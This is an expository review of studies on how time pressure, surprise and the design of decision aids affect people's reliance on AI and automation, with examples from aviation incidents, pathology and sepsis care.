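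Extra time can also help people reject bad advice. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course, based on ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. After some training, the workers made 36 predictions, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each, and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed the AI's correct prediction. Participants disagreed with these false predictions 48 per cent of the time when they had ten seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI in about a tenth of the other cases, however long they had, so extra time didn't make them disagree more in general.

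Rastogi and colleagues describe anchoring with a formula for how a person weighs the evidence:

odds of passing = (facts)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The first term is how much more likely these facts are for a student who passes than for one who fails. The second is the same ratio for the AI's prediction, and the third is the person's odds before seeing either. If all three exponents are one, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence. Anchoring means β is above one, so the person gives the AI's prediction too much weight.

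But a low α would also make people agree with the AI more, because they would give the facts too little weight. Ten seconds may be too short to take in ten facts about a student. Participants never made a prediction without seeing the AI's, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a longer limit reduced the AI's influence or gave people time to work out an answer. The second explanation is closer to a change in how people reason.

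### Hurried people don't always follow

More than a decade before most of these experiments, *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice and Keller, 2009) found that following an automated aid can improve performance. Participants searched for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an aid. When they had plenty of time, they tended to ignore even a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, a follow-up, participants under time pressure tended to follow the aid and did as well as it or better. When the aid was unreliable, time pressure worsened the combined performance of participant and aid.

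*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports a different result with X-ray images of luggage. Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image. In the first experiment, they saw the aid's advice before inspecting, and time pressure hurt their performance whether or not they had an aid. If they had followed a highly reliable aid when hurried, the shorter limit should have made little difference to their performance. In the second experiment, the advice came after their own inspection, and time pressure hurt only those without an aid.

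This seems to conflict with Swaroop and colleagues' finding that showing the advice first suits people in a hurry. But the tasks differ in how much work the advice can save. In the alien puzzles, a recommendation and its explanation could replace much of the work of applying the rules. A luggage screener who sees "no weapon" still has to search the whole image to confirm it, so the advice saves her time only if she doesn't check. Rieger and Manzey also compared the two orders across separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment.

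When people have to ask for automated help, some never do. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students, five minutes to assign missiles to missions. They could do it by hand or ask the computer for a plan that would meet the basic constraints but probably wouldn't be the best. In one of two scenarios, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. The odds of asking the computer were about twice as high in that scenario (95 per cent interval 1.2 to 3.4).

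But several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer after the change and had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and expected to do better by hand. The person who did best under pressure asked for the computer's plan, judged it good enough and improved one pair of assignments. The new orders also made existing plans out of date, so some people may have asked for help because they needed a new plan rather than because they were short of time.

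A time limit may not change reliance much when people already depend on the machine. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 485 people solved puzzles with access to an AI assistant. Half had a strict 30-second limit per puzzle. The limit generally lowered accuracy, but people still relied heavily on the assistant.

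### Do people check less?

Most of these experiments recorded answers and response times, which can't show how thoroughly anyone checked. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured the search itself. Participants had to move the mouse to uncover parts of an X-ray image, which showed how much of it each person had inspected. They had five or ten seconds per image, and in half of the trials they also had an aid that was right 85 per cent of the time.

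Under the shorter limit, people uncovered less of the images that contained no target, and they performed worse even with the aid. Anyone with half the time will uncover less, with or without advice. The reduction in uncovering would show that time pressure makes people trust a machine instead of looking only if it were larger with the aid than without it.

### Does a deadline change how people reason?

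The experiments differ most in whether people had an answer of their own before they saw the machine's.

| Study | Less and more time | Own answer before the advice? | What happened with less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds, no limit | Recorded two weeks earlier | Estimates closer to the AI's |
| Hua and colleagues | 2 seconds, 10 seconds | Yes | More changes of answer |
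| Cao and colleagues | Shorter or longer final decision | Yes | Less following of the AI |
| Swaroop and colleagues | 60-second timer, no timer | Only in some groups | More bad advice followed when it came first |
| Rastogi and colleagues | 10 seconds, 25 seconds | Not recorded | Less disagreement with false predictions |
| Boussemart and colleagues | 90 seconds to replan, no replanning | Not recorded | More requests for a computer plan |

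Hua and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both required participants to answer on their own before seeing the advice, so everyone began by reasoning forward. These experiments can't show whether hurried people would have skipped that step if they could. In the experiments where the advice came first, people could skip their own reasoning, but nobody recorded whether they did. The pathologists' earlier estimates show roughly what they would have said alone, but not whether a pathologist with ten seconds formed an estimate before looking at the AI's.

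None of these experiments shows that a deadline moves people from forward to backward reasoning. Boussemart and colleagues did look for a change of strategy in the order of people's mouse actions, such as browsing, evaluating and then selecting a missile. They found no significant difference under time pressure, even though people asked the computer for help more often. With 16 participants, they could have missed a real change, and the order of clicks is weak evidence of where an idea came from.

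People can sometimes report such changes themselves. In *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, by Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues, 16 students who worked without a decision aid rated their approach on a scale from "scrambled" to "strategic". They rated it as less strategic when they had three minutes than when they had 13 or 18, but their mouse clicks did not show the difference.

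Among the 32 airline pilots, more in each of the four groups came up with their own options after Hamburg closed, when they were not rushed, than after the engine failure. This hints that urgency matters, but the two problems also called for different kinds of airport, so the difference might have appeared even with equal time for both.

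## What happens when a normal situation suddenly turns abnormal?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that preparation helps a pilot reason forward in an emergency only if it still fits the situation when she has to decide. Across the three flights in their simulator study, continuous support helped pilots most in the medical emergency, and less after the engine failure and the airport closure. They attributed this to disruption, a break between normal flight and the emergency decision that makes earlier preparation out of date or irrelevant.

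### Two ways to lose a plan

When the passenger fell ill, the pilots had nothing to do but choose an airport, so a plan made during the cruise still applied.

After the engine failure, pilots first had to secure the engine. This took several minutes, and the aircraft covered a lot of ground in that time. The pilots still had a rough idea of the weather and the airports around them, but the distances had changed, so their preparation was outdated and they had to reorient themselves before choosing.

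When Hamburg closed, the pilots' preparation for an urgent landing was irrelevant. Their information about the nearest runways was still correct, but they now had plenty of time and needed a suitable airport near Hamburg.

A tool can fix outdated preparation fairly easily by refreshing its figures, as this one did. Irrelevant preparation is harder to fix. Newer figures about the nearest runway don't help a pilot who needs to know where her passengers can catch a train, and she may not notice that she is answering the wrong question.

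| Flight | Order | Urgency | Between the first sign of trouble and the choice of airport | Earlier preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | First | Medium | Several minutes securing the engine | Outdated |
| Medical emergency | Second | Extreme | Nothing | Still applied |
| Airport closure | Third | None | Nothing | Irrelevant |

After the engine failure, two of the eight pilots with continuous support still used a plan they had made in normal flight, and two did so when Hamburg closed. None of the eight who also received recommendations did so on either flight. These are the researchers' counts, and the true numbers may be higher, since pilots could use a plan without mentioning it.

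### Was disruption really the cause?

The researchers came up with this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted that continuous support would encourage forward reasoning, but not that it would do so more on one flight than on another. The explanation may be right, but it can't be tested on the same three flights it was devised to explain.

The flights differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of disruption. Several pilots said in interviews that urgency had determined how they looked for airports, and the researchers accept this as the main reason pilots considered different options on different flights. They use disruption only to explain why the kind of support mattered more on one flight than on the others. But urgency could explain that too, because a pilot with a dying passenger has a strong reason to use any plan she already has, while one with an hour to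 spare can start again.

Geography may also have mattered. The flight from Tenerife crosses a long stretch of open sea with unusually few airports in reach, so pilots could easily choose one in advance. Central Europe has many more, so a pilot flying over it would have to keep revising her choice.

All the pilots also flew the three flights in the same order, and the trouble began only a couple of minutes into each one. On the first flight, those with continuous support had just learned to use the tool. By the second, they knew an emergency was coming soon and could prepare for it. The benefit may have appeared weaker for the engine failure simply because that flight came first.

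The decision times don't fit the explanation well. If the engine failure had spoiled the pilots' preparation, continuous support should have saved less time there than in the medical emergency. Instead, continuous support alone clearly saved time only after the engine failure. That may be because pilots had more airports to compare there, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but it still shows that pilots can benefit a good deal from the support after a disruption.

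There is little evidence for the researchers' claim that pilots "tended to revert to backward reasoning" after a disruption. Pilots who had only continuous support received no recommendation to reason backward from, so only the group with both kinds of help could have reverted in this sense. Three pilots in that group considered only the tool's top recommendation after the engine failure, but the researchers say these pilots may already have had that airport in mind. When Hamburg closed, all eight came up with options of their own.

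A better test would vary only what came before the emergency. Every pilot could face the same one, such as a heart attack on board over the same stretch of sea. For one group, it would interrupt normal flight. A second group would first spend five minutes on a technical fault while the aircraft flew far enough to change which airport was nearest. A third would handle the same fault while circling back to where they started. If only the second group lost the benefit of continuous support, the cause would be the pilots' outdated picture of the situation. If the third group lost it too, the interruption or the extra work would be enough to explain the loss.

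A separate comparison is needed to test whether preparation helps more when it is relevant to the problem pilots face. One group of pilots would use a tool that helped them prepare for an urgent landing, and another would use a tool that helped them prepare for a closed destination. Both groups would then face both problems, in random order and with the same time to decide. If relevance matters, each tool should help most with the problem it was built for.

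Both experiments would need a comparison group without continuous support. The researchers should also ask some of the pilots, just before the trouble starts, where they would land if they had to. They shouldn't ask all of them, because the question might prompt a pilot to make a plan.

The groups would have to be much larger than eight. Suppose half the pilots in one group and three-quarters in another would choose a poor airport. The researchers would need about 58 pilots in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference.

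### Startle and surprise

The simulator study left out much of what makes the start of an emergency difficult. An on-screen message told the pilots that engine 1 had failed and would not restart, so they didn't have to work out what was wrong. On a real flight, the crew may have to diagnose the problem themselves while frightened.

In *Quantifying Startle and Surprise*, a dissertation on how pilots react to sudden events, Chen (2025) separates two reactions that people often confuse. Startle is the body's response to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. The reflex begins within about 20 to 50 milliseconds and can briefly disrupt a skilled movement, which usually returns to normal within five to ten seconds. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expected and what she observes. It can occur without any such stimulus and can last until she finds an explanation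 that fits.

Annemarie Landman and her colleagues combined the two in a 2017 model. In this model, a pilot interprets what she sees through a frame, which is her current understanding of the situation and how its parts relate. As long as events fit the frame, she can respond quickly and with little effort. When something doesn't fit, she has to find or build a new frame, which takes concentration. Stress makes it harder to notice the relevant cues and to change frames. Startle and a threat that doesn't go away both add to the stress.

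A pilot who hasn't yet changed frames can reason forward and still go wrong, because she starts from a mistaken idea of what is happening. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, citing Landman's work, describes how attention can narrow at this point. The pilot looks for confirmation of her first interpretation when she should be looking for new information. According to Landman, Groen and colleagues in *Keep Calm and Reframe*, even a minor surprise can trigger a reflex instead of analysis.

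Most surprises do no harm, however. Chen cites a survey in which 200 airline pilots reported being surprised by their automation about three times a year. Of the 180 cases they described, only 1 per cent led to damage or other serious consequences. Pilots evidently often change frames successfully, but accident reports cover the cases in which they failed to.

Chen also tested how startle and surprise affect thinking. Twenty-six professional pilots flew eight scenarios in a moving simulator while responding to sounds. A slow response suggested that the emergency was using up the pilot's attention. Pilots who reported being more startled responded more slowly, but surprise had no significant effect. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* also reports that the more startling scenarios did not produce slower responses overall. Differences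 in workload between the scenarios may have hidden the effect.

Surprise may still be harmful, because a pilot can respond promptly to a sound while misunderstanding why her aircraft is descending. To test whether surprise makes people change frames too late, researchers would have to measure what the pilots believed was happening and when they changed their minds.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) presented 18 airline pilots with three emergencies that pilots practise regularly, both in the familiar way and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies were presented in the familiar way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected. The researchers suggested that predictable training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding to abnormal events but little in recognising them.

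Their result is also relevant to the study by Zhang and colleagues, whose pilots expected trouble and learned what it was from a message. If an unannounced emergency makes even a practised response unreliable, a plan made in quiet cruise may be harder to use on a real flight than it was in the simulator. But a pilot who is struggling to think may benefit more from a plan. Neither study tested this, and Chen's pilots had no decision aid, so it is also unclear whether startled people are more likely to accept a recommendation.

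### Taking over from the automation

An operator who has been monitoring a machine may have to take control just when the situation becomes difficult. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. She may understand the situation less well than someone who has been doing the work, and she may be out of practice. She also has to find out what the machine was doing, and perhaps whether it is still doing it.

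Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments on the amount of automation. People generally performed better with more automation when it worked, but worse when it failed. Failures were most likely to harm performance once the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the boundary between a status display and a recommendation.

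Jamieson and Skraaning later looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. They questioned whether results from simpler laboratory tasks carry over to complex work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the effect. The prediction is about what happens when automation fails, so a fair test needs comparable failures at each level of automation. Such failures are hard to stage in a realistic plant without changing the rest of the operators' job. The trade-off has good support in controlled tasks, but its size for experienced crews at work is less certain.

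The captain of Loganair flight 6780 got into trouble because he didn't know that the autopilot was still engaged. Chen recounts that in December 2014, lightning struck the Saab 2000 as it approached Sumburgh in Shetland at 2,000 feet. The captain abandoned the approach and pulled the nose up to climb, but the autopilot was still set to hold 2,000 feet and counteracted his inputs. The aircraft reached 4,000 feet, then pitched down and fell at up to 9,500 feet a minute. It was 1,100 feet above the sea when an unrelated computer fault switched the autopilot off and the captain's inputs took effect.

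The pilot had flown 4,640 hours on an older type, the Saab 340, and only 143 on the Saab 2000. In a training exercise on the Saab 340, a lightning strike had caused an electrical failure that disconnected the autopilot. Chen suggests that the pilot therefore assumed the autopilot was off and thought lightning damage had made the controls heavy. A caution on his display and repeated chimes indicated that he and the autopilot were working against each other, but he didn't act on them.

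The captain had even included a possible lightning strike in his briefing, after a controller mentioned that lightning had hit an antenna at the airport. So he had prepared recently, and for the right emergency. If Chen is right, his preparation failed because it included a false belief about the aircraft. That is a third way for a plan to fail, and perhaps the most dangerous, because a pilot whose plan seems to fit has no reason to reconsider it.

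Chen's account of the captain's thoughts is partly guesswork, as the dissertation acknowledges. Chen explains the incident with three psychological models, including Landman's, and all three fit reasonably well, so the case is a useful illustration but can't show which model is correct. Nobody measured the captain's stress, for example, so he may have been calm and simply mistaken.

### Why the aid is more likely to be wrong

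Designers can test an aid thoroughly only on situations they have thought of, and those tend to be the common ones. The aid may therefore have an excellent record and still be unreliable when someone needs it most. Suppose 95 per cent of diversions are familiar, and a tool gives good advice in 99 per cent of those but in only 60 per cent of the unusual ones. Its advice will be good about 97 per cent of the time overall. A pilot who trusts it on the basis of that overall figure will trust it far too much when something unusual happens.

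An emergency can also cause the error directly. The power cut at Hamburg left pilots needing advice, and it also filled Hanover, the recommended airport, with other diverted aircraft. An engine failure can create the same kind of problem by changing how an aircraft performs. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study asked whether the tool's figure for spare runway accounted for how a technical failure affects landing. If it didn't, a figure that was correct for normal landings would be wrong in the emergency it was meant for.

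The same problem affects paper checklists. On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of geese just after takeoff from LaGuardia Airport, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. The plane, an Airbus A320, had a computer system that detected failures and displayed what the crew should do. But a double engine failure was one of six cases in which the airline told its pilots to use a printed checklist instead. The first officer knew this at once because he had just finished his training.

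He turned to a three-page checklist that Airbus had written for failures above 20,000 feet. Airliners spend most of their time at such heights, so Airbus had assumed that a double failure would most likely happen there. Flight 1549 never got above about 3,060 feet. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes what followed. (The NTSB is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States.)

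The checklist called for a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft was too low and slow to reach it. The first officer still spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them, because he couldn't tell how badly they were damaged. The crew finished about a third of the checklist and never reached the part about landing on water. The aircraft came down on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike, and all 155 people on board got out.

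The captain immediately started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity. The checklist put this step after the attempts to restart the engines, and the crew never got that far. Starting the unit early kept the electrical power on and preserved the computer protections that help prevent a stall.

Checklist writers choose the steps long before anyone knows the details of the flight, so a checklist isn't quite a recommendation. But it shows how a set answer can use up time when its assumptions don't hold. The NTSB asked for checklists with points where the crew stop and consider whether they are still in the right place. It also wanted engines to indicate to pilots whether they could still produce thrust. With that information, the first officer could have stopped trying to restart the engines and turned to the landing.

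The crew's training had the same gap. In the simulator, US Airways pilots practised a double engine failure at 25,000 feet, but one engine always restarted, so they never had to land without power. This is irrelevant preparation on a larger scale, although the captain said afterwards that his training had "absolutely" helped.

### What the record shows about the captain's choice

The cockpit recording partly shows how the captain chose the river. About a minute after the bird strike, he told the controller that he didn't think they could get back to LaGuardia and that they might end up in the Hudson. A little over a minute later he ruled out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, and seconds after that he said they would be in the river. The captain brought up the river himself, while the controller was offering runways. By the definition used here, he was reasoning forward, at least about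 where to land.

In interviews after the landing, he said that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he had fallen short he would have had nowhere else to go. He judged that the river was long, wide and smooth enough. These reasons make sense, but the recording can't show whether he weighed them at the time or recognised the river as the answer and explained it later.

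Simulator tests supported his decision. Pilots who knew what was coming turned back immediately after the bird strike and reached a runway in eight of 15 attempts. Investigators made only one attempt with a 35-second delay, to allow for finding out what had happened and deciding what to do, and it failed. A single attempt can't give a precise estimate of the chances, but it does show how quickly an option can be lost while people are still working out what is wrong.

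He remembered keeping his speed safely above the minimum for a proper margin against a stall, but the flight recorder shows that he was 15 to 19 knots below that minimum in the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed the low speed partly to stress and workload. Warnings about the ground had also suppressed the low-speed warning. Someone can therefore make a good decision about where to land while losing track of something else, and his later account may not reveal it.

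### When the machine has already decided

In a more recent emergency, two pilots faced a situation in which a machine was already carrying out a solution. Garmin's Autoland system can choose an airport, fly there and land, and is mainly meant to save the people on board when the pilot can't fly. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system took over and landed it safely near Denver. Garmin said this was the first time anyone had used Autoland in an emergency (ABC News, *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use*, 2025).

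Two pilots were on board, both conscious, with no passengers. According to Flying's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test*, the system activated itself at about 23,000 feet. After some confusion, the pilots decided to leave it engaged and monitor it because flying conditions were complex. In its first statement, the Federal Aviation Administration said that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the system "was activated", but did not say how.

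A captain who reads "divert to Casablanca" has to act before the aircraft goes there, whereas these pilots had to act to stop the system from carrying out its choice. That gave them a reason to leave it alone if they were busy or unsure, whatever they thought of the choice. But they may also have deliberately left it alone, since they could watch what it did and take over if it made a mistake.

The outcome is an exception to the argument that automated aids fail in unusual situations. Autoland landed the aircraft even though the pilots were conscious, which is not the situation it was mainly built for. However, designers can easily foresee a loss of cabin pressure, and an automatic landing depends mostly on things a computer can measure.

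The published accounts don't show how the pilots reasoned. They don't include which airport the pilots would have chosen, or whether they had one in mind when the system took over. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, praising the pilots' "exceptional judgment". The pilots may well have shown it, but the plane would have landed in the same place whether they had compared every airport in reach or simply watched the system work.

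## Which designs keep people reasoning forward, and at what cost?

A designer can help people reason forward by leaving out the machine's answer, or by showing it only after people have worked out their own. In most experiments, people then followed fewer of the machine's mistakes. But few experiments found better decisions overall, and people often took longer.

### Easing the hard step

Zhang and Reicherts recommend "process-oriented support", in which the designer finds out which step of a decision gives people the most trouble and builds a tool for that step, but leaves the decision to the user. For the pilots in the diversion study, the hard step was collecting information from several sources, so the tool put it all in one table. For a pathologist, the hard step might be finding a few small structures in a huge image, and a tool could mark places to look without naming a disease.

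The case for this approach is strongest when decisions are difficult. In two earlier studies by Zhang and Reicherts's group, people often judged recommendations well when the decision was easy but relied on them far too much when it was hard. Zhang and Reicherts explain that a recommendation does little to help an unsure person understand the problem, so she has nothing to judge it by. A tool that first helped her understand the facts would give her some basis for agreeing or disagreeing.

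They also distinguish between providing data, curating it and interpreting it. Showing a table of runway lengths provides data, highlighting the short runways curates it, and recommending "divert to Hanover" interprets it. They warn that interpretation can easily reduce people's autonomy. But curation can sway people too, as it did when red cells discouraged some pilots from choosing Berlin.

The study of pilots is the closest test of process-oriented support. Zhang and Reicherts cite it as showing that this support led to less overreliance than recommendations did, but the difference was only two pilots. Process-oriented support also takes more design work, because the hard step differs from job to job. For example, a table that gathers facts is little help to a stock investor whose main problem is sticking to a strategy when the market moves.

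### Evidence without a verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposed a design called evaluative AI. The tool may rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any. The person picks an option to examine, and the tool shows the evidence for and against it. A captain with Hanover in mind could ask for the case against Hanover, then for the case against Berlin.

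Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of this with 302 people online, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each house came with six facts, such as its age and location. A model measured how strongly each fact supported each price range:

weight of evidence = log [P(fact | this price range) / P(fact | the other price ranges)]

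Suppose a location is twice as common among expensive houses as among the rest. The ratio is two and its logarithm is positive, so the location is evidence for a high price. If the location were half as common among expensive houses, the logarithm would be negative and the location would be evidence against a high price.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right | Brier score |
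|---|---|---|---|
| The model's prediction and the evidence for it | 74% | 18% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, without the prediction | 54% | 41% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against every price range | 53% | 24% | 0.27 |

*The Brier score measures how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth, so lower is better.*

People who saw evidence for every price range agreed with far fewer of the model's mistakes than those who saw its prediction. They also rejected more of its correct predictions, but their judgments were slightly better overall. Simply hiding the prediction worked less well. People in that group didn't know which price the evidence referred to, and many ignored it.

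Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people agree with the model less. If the model had been right more than about three-quarters of the time, and people had behaved the same way, those who saw its prediction would have picked the right price more often than those who didn't.

Showing people the evidence can also amount to telling them the model's answer. If all price ranges are equally likely beforehand, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight of evidence, so anyone who adds up the evidence will reach the same answer. For one house, the evidence favoured a medium price and counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was actually high.

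*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In Germany, 375 people read 20 facts about each of four strangers and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. The evaluative AI group had to click to see the evidence for and against the person earning that much. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only a recommendation, although these differences could be due to chance. Only 63 per cent of the evaluative AI group opened the evidence for all four strangers.

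Afterwards, participants described how they had decided. People without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 facts about the strangers. Those with evaluative AI mentioned 1.6, slightly fewer than people who had received recommendations. If these descriptions reflect how people reasoned, evaluative AI led them to consider fewer facts than people without AI did, although it was meant to make them think for themselves.

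The number of options may explain why the two experiments disagree. In the house-price experiment, which had three price ranges, the evidence drew people's attention to alternatives. The income experiment had only two possible answers, so evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one, which made the display much like an explained recommendation. A captain choosing among several airports faces a decision more like the one about house prices.

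Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, investigated how much evidence people want before they say yes. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some of the themes were impostors. The researchers calculated each person's threshold from two rates:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of impostors she accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts half of the real themes and 16 per cent of the impostors has a threshold of about 0.5. The threshold is lower for people who say yes more readily.

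All the groups were about equally accurate, but people who received a recommendation had a threshold 0.19 lower than people without AI. Adding an explanation made it 0.34 lower. The threshold was still 0.21 lower when people could explore other interpretations alongside the recommendation. People who saw evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly from those without AI.

Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias because a test of accuracy would miss it. But the evidence group's threshold was also slightly lower, by 0.09, and the difference between 0.09 and 0.19 could be due to chance. People without AI were already cautious, so a lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. It would be worse in the paper's opening example, where an analyst searches files for a suspect, if saying yes too readily meant accusing an innocent person.

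*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* raises the objection that evaluative AI takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. Kornowicz found no significant difference in how demanding participants considered the task, but they made only four estimates. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the design on formal models of argument, so that people can contest the evidence and several AI models can debate it. This might help when the evidence is misleading, but it wouldn't help people who never open the evidence.

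### Questions instead of answers

A tool can also include questions for the operator. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, built a prototype for clinicians who treat chronic low back pain. It adds five questions to a copy of a tool that clinicians already use to predict how likely each of three treatments is to succeed.

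One question is whether the patient's age of 47 matters, since it is close to a warning threshold of 50. Another is when the patient had earlier surgery, and where on the spine. A third is whether it is possible to change the patient's expected recovery from "no" to "yes", which would raise the predicted success of surgery from 23 to 46 per cent. To find the third question, the program tries every combination of the patient's details and picks the smallest change that has the largest effect on the prediction.

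Six spine specialists doubted that the questions would help them much. They already took earlier surgery into account, and they thought the patient's age was less important. But they could imagine the questions helping a clinician who was losing concentration at the end of the day, or a novice who might otherwise accept the prediction. A novice might not realize, for example, that the tool gives earlier surgery a lot of weight even though an operation 20 years ago may hardly matter. The specialists also wanted questions that they could answer and act on, and that they would not already have asked themselves.

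The prototype shows its predictions next to the questions, so a clinician who hasn't yet formed a view starts from the prediction. One question is whether the prediction has changed her initial judgement, which applies only if she had one. The questions may therefore make backward reasoning more thorough, but they would have to come before the predictions to encourage forward reasoning.

Zhang and Reicherts describe a chatbot that asked questions without giving an answer. It got experienced stock investors to consider things they had neglected about a planned purchase. But its questions followed fixed rules, and some had little to do with what the investor was thinking. Fischer and colleagues are trying to make questions more flexible by having a language model write them. A few of the model's questions mentioned facts that were not in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels, and a clinician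 could waste time looking for them.

### One piece of information at a time

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) treat a decision aid as a collection of cues, separate pieces of AI information that can each influence a decision. They studied the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors must decide how much fluid to give, whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure, and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics.

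The researchers designed eight kinds of cue. Some described unusual features of the patient, while others predicted risks, showed what doctors had done in similar cases, or recommended a plan. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training thought aloud through four cases, three with cues and one without.

Just naming a treatment seems to have influenced the doctors. For a patient the researchers called Richard, every version of the tool mentioned diuretics. Twelve of the 19 doctors with the tool considered diuretics, and nine prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without it considered them. If the mention made no difference, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about one time in 16. A list of options can therefore steer people even if it doesn't mark any as best.

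Other cues prompted doctors to reason for themselves. The tool flagged a history of heart valve disease in a patient called Deborah, but her notes said that a recent scan had found none. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for other signs of how well her heart was working and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. The tool would have suggested the opposite, so they were not simply following it. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

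Complex sepsis cases often have no clear right answer, so it is hard to say whether either influence was good for the patient. The doctors also disagreed about which cues they wanted and when. One wanted to look through a case alone before seeing which features were unusual, and another wanted the tool to remove options that no reasonable doctor would choose.

### Answering first

Some designs give a complete recommendation but make people think before they see or accept it. Researchers call these measures cognitive forcing functions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), they come from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

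In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three such designs with showing the AI's advice immediately, in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Some had to click to see the advice, and others waited 30 seconds for it while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image.

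The simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. People followed these mistakes 48 per cent of the time with the forcing designs and 64 per cent of the time when they saw the advice immediately. They found the right ingredient in 27 per cent of these meals with the forcing designs and 8 per cent with immediate advice. People without any AI found it in 49 per cent, so the forcing designs prevented less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

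Across all the meals, people did about equally well with the forcing designs and with immediate advice, which implies that forcing made them do slightly worse when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a compulsory wait to a button.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but on average they did not like them significantly less. People who enjoy thinking hard did like them less, even though they gained the most from them. People might also grow more impatient with an imposed delay if they faced it every day at work, and a pilot who discovered that it was artificial could reasonably resent it.

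Another objection is that people who have already answered may ignore good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the image. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, and when the AI disagreed, they changed their minds only 5 per cent of the time. This group found the AI useful for 17 per cent of the images, compared with 36 per cent for the group that saw its assessment immediately, but the difference was not statistically significant.

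The radiologists' stubbornness did little harm, and both groups were about equally accurate, at 90 and 91 per cent. The AI was more accurate overall than the radiologists, but only about half of the findings it flagged were real, so the radiologists were often right to ignore a flag.

The experiment also gives unusually clear evidence that a highlight can steer experts. The AI showed its confidence in every finding, and added a red triangle if that confidence was at least 60 per cent. There is little difference between 59 and 60 per cent, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that point must come mostly from the triangle. The chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's assessment immediately, and by 11 among those who answered first. The difference between the groups came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, perhaps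 because radiologists looked more carefully when a mistake would have been serious.

### Responding to the person's own answer

Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich compared two tools in a pilot study with 32 hospital technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. One tool completed parts of the analysis on request. The other, a critiquing system, monitored the technologists as they did the analysis themselves and criticised their work.

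The technologists made 29 per cent more errors with the tool that did parts of the work for them. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how many errors they made. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, describes a second experiment, in which technologists who had a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases than those who had no help.

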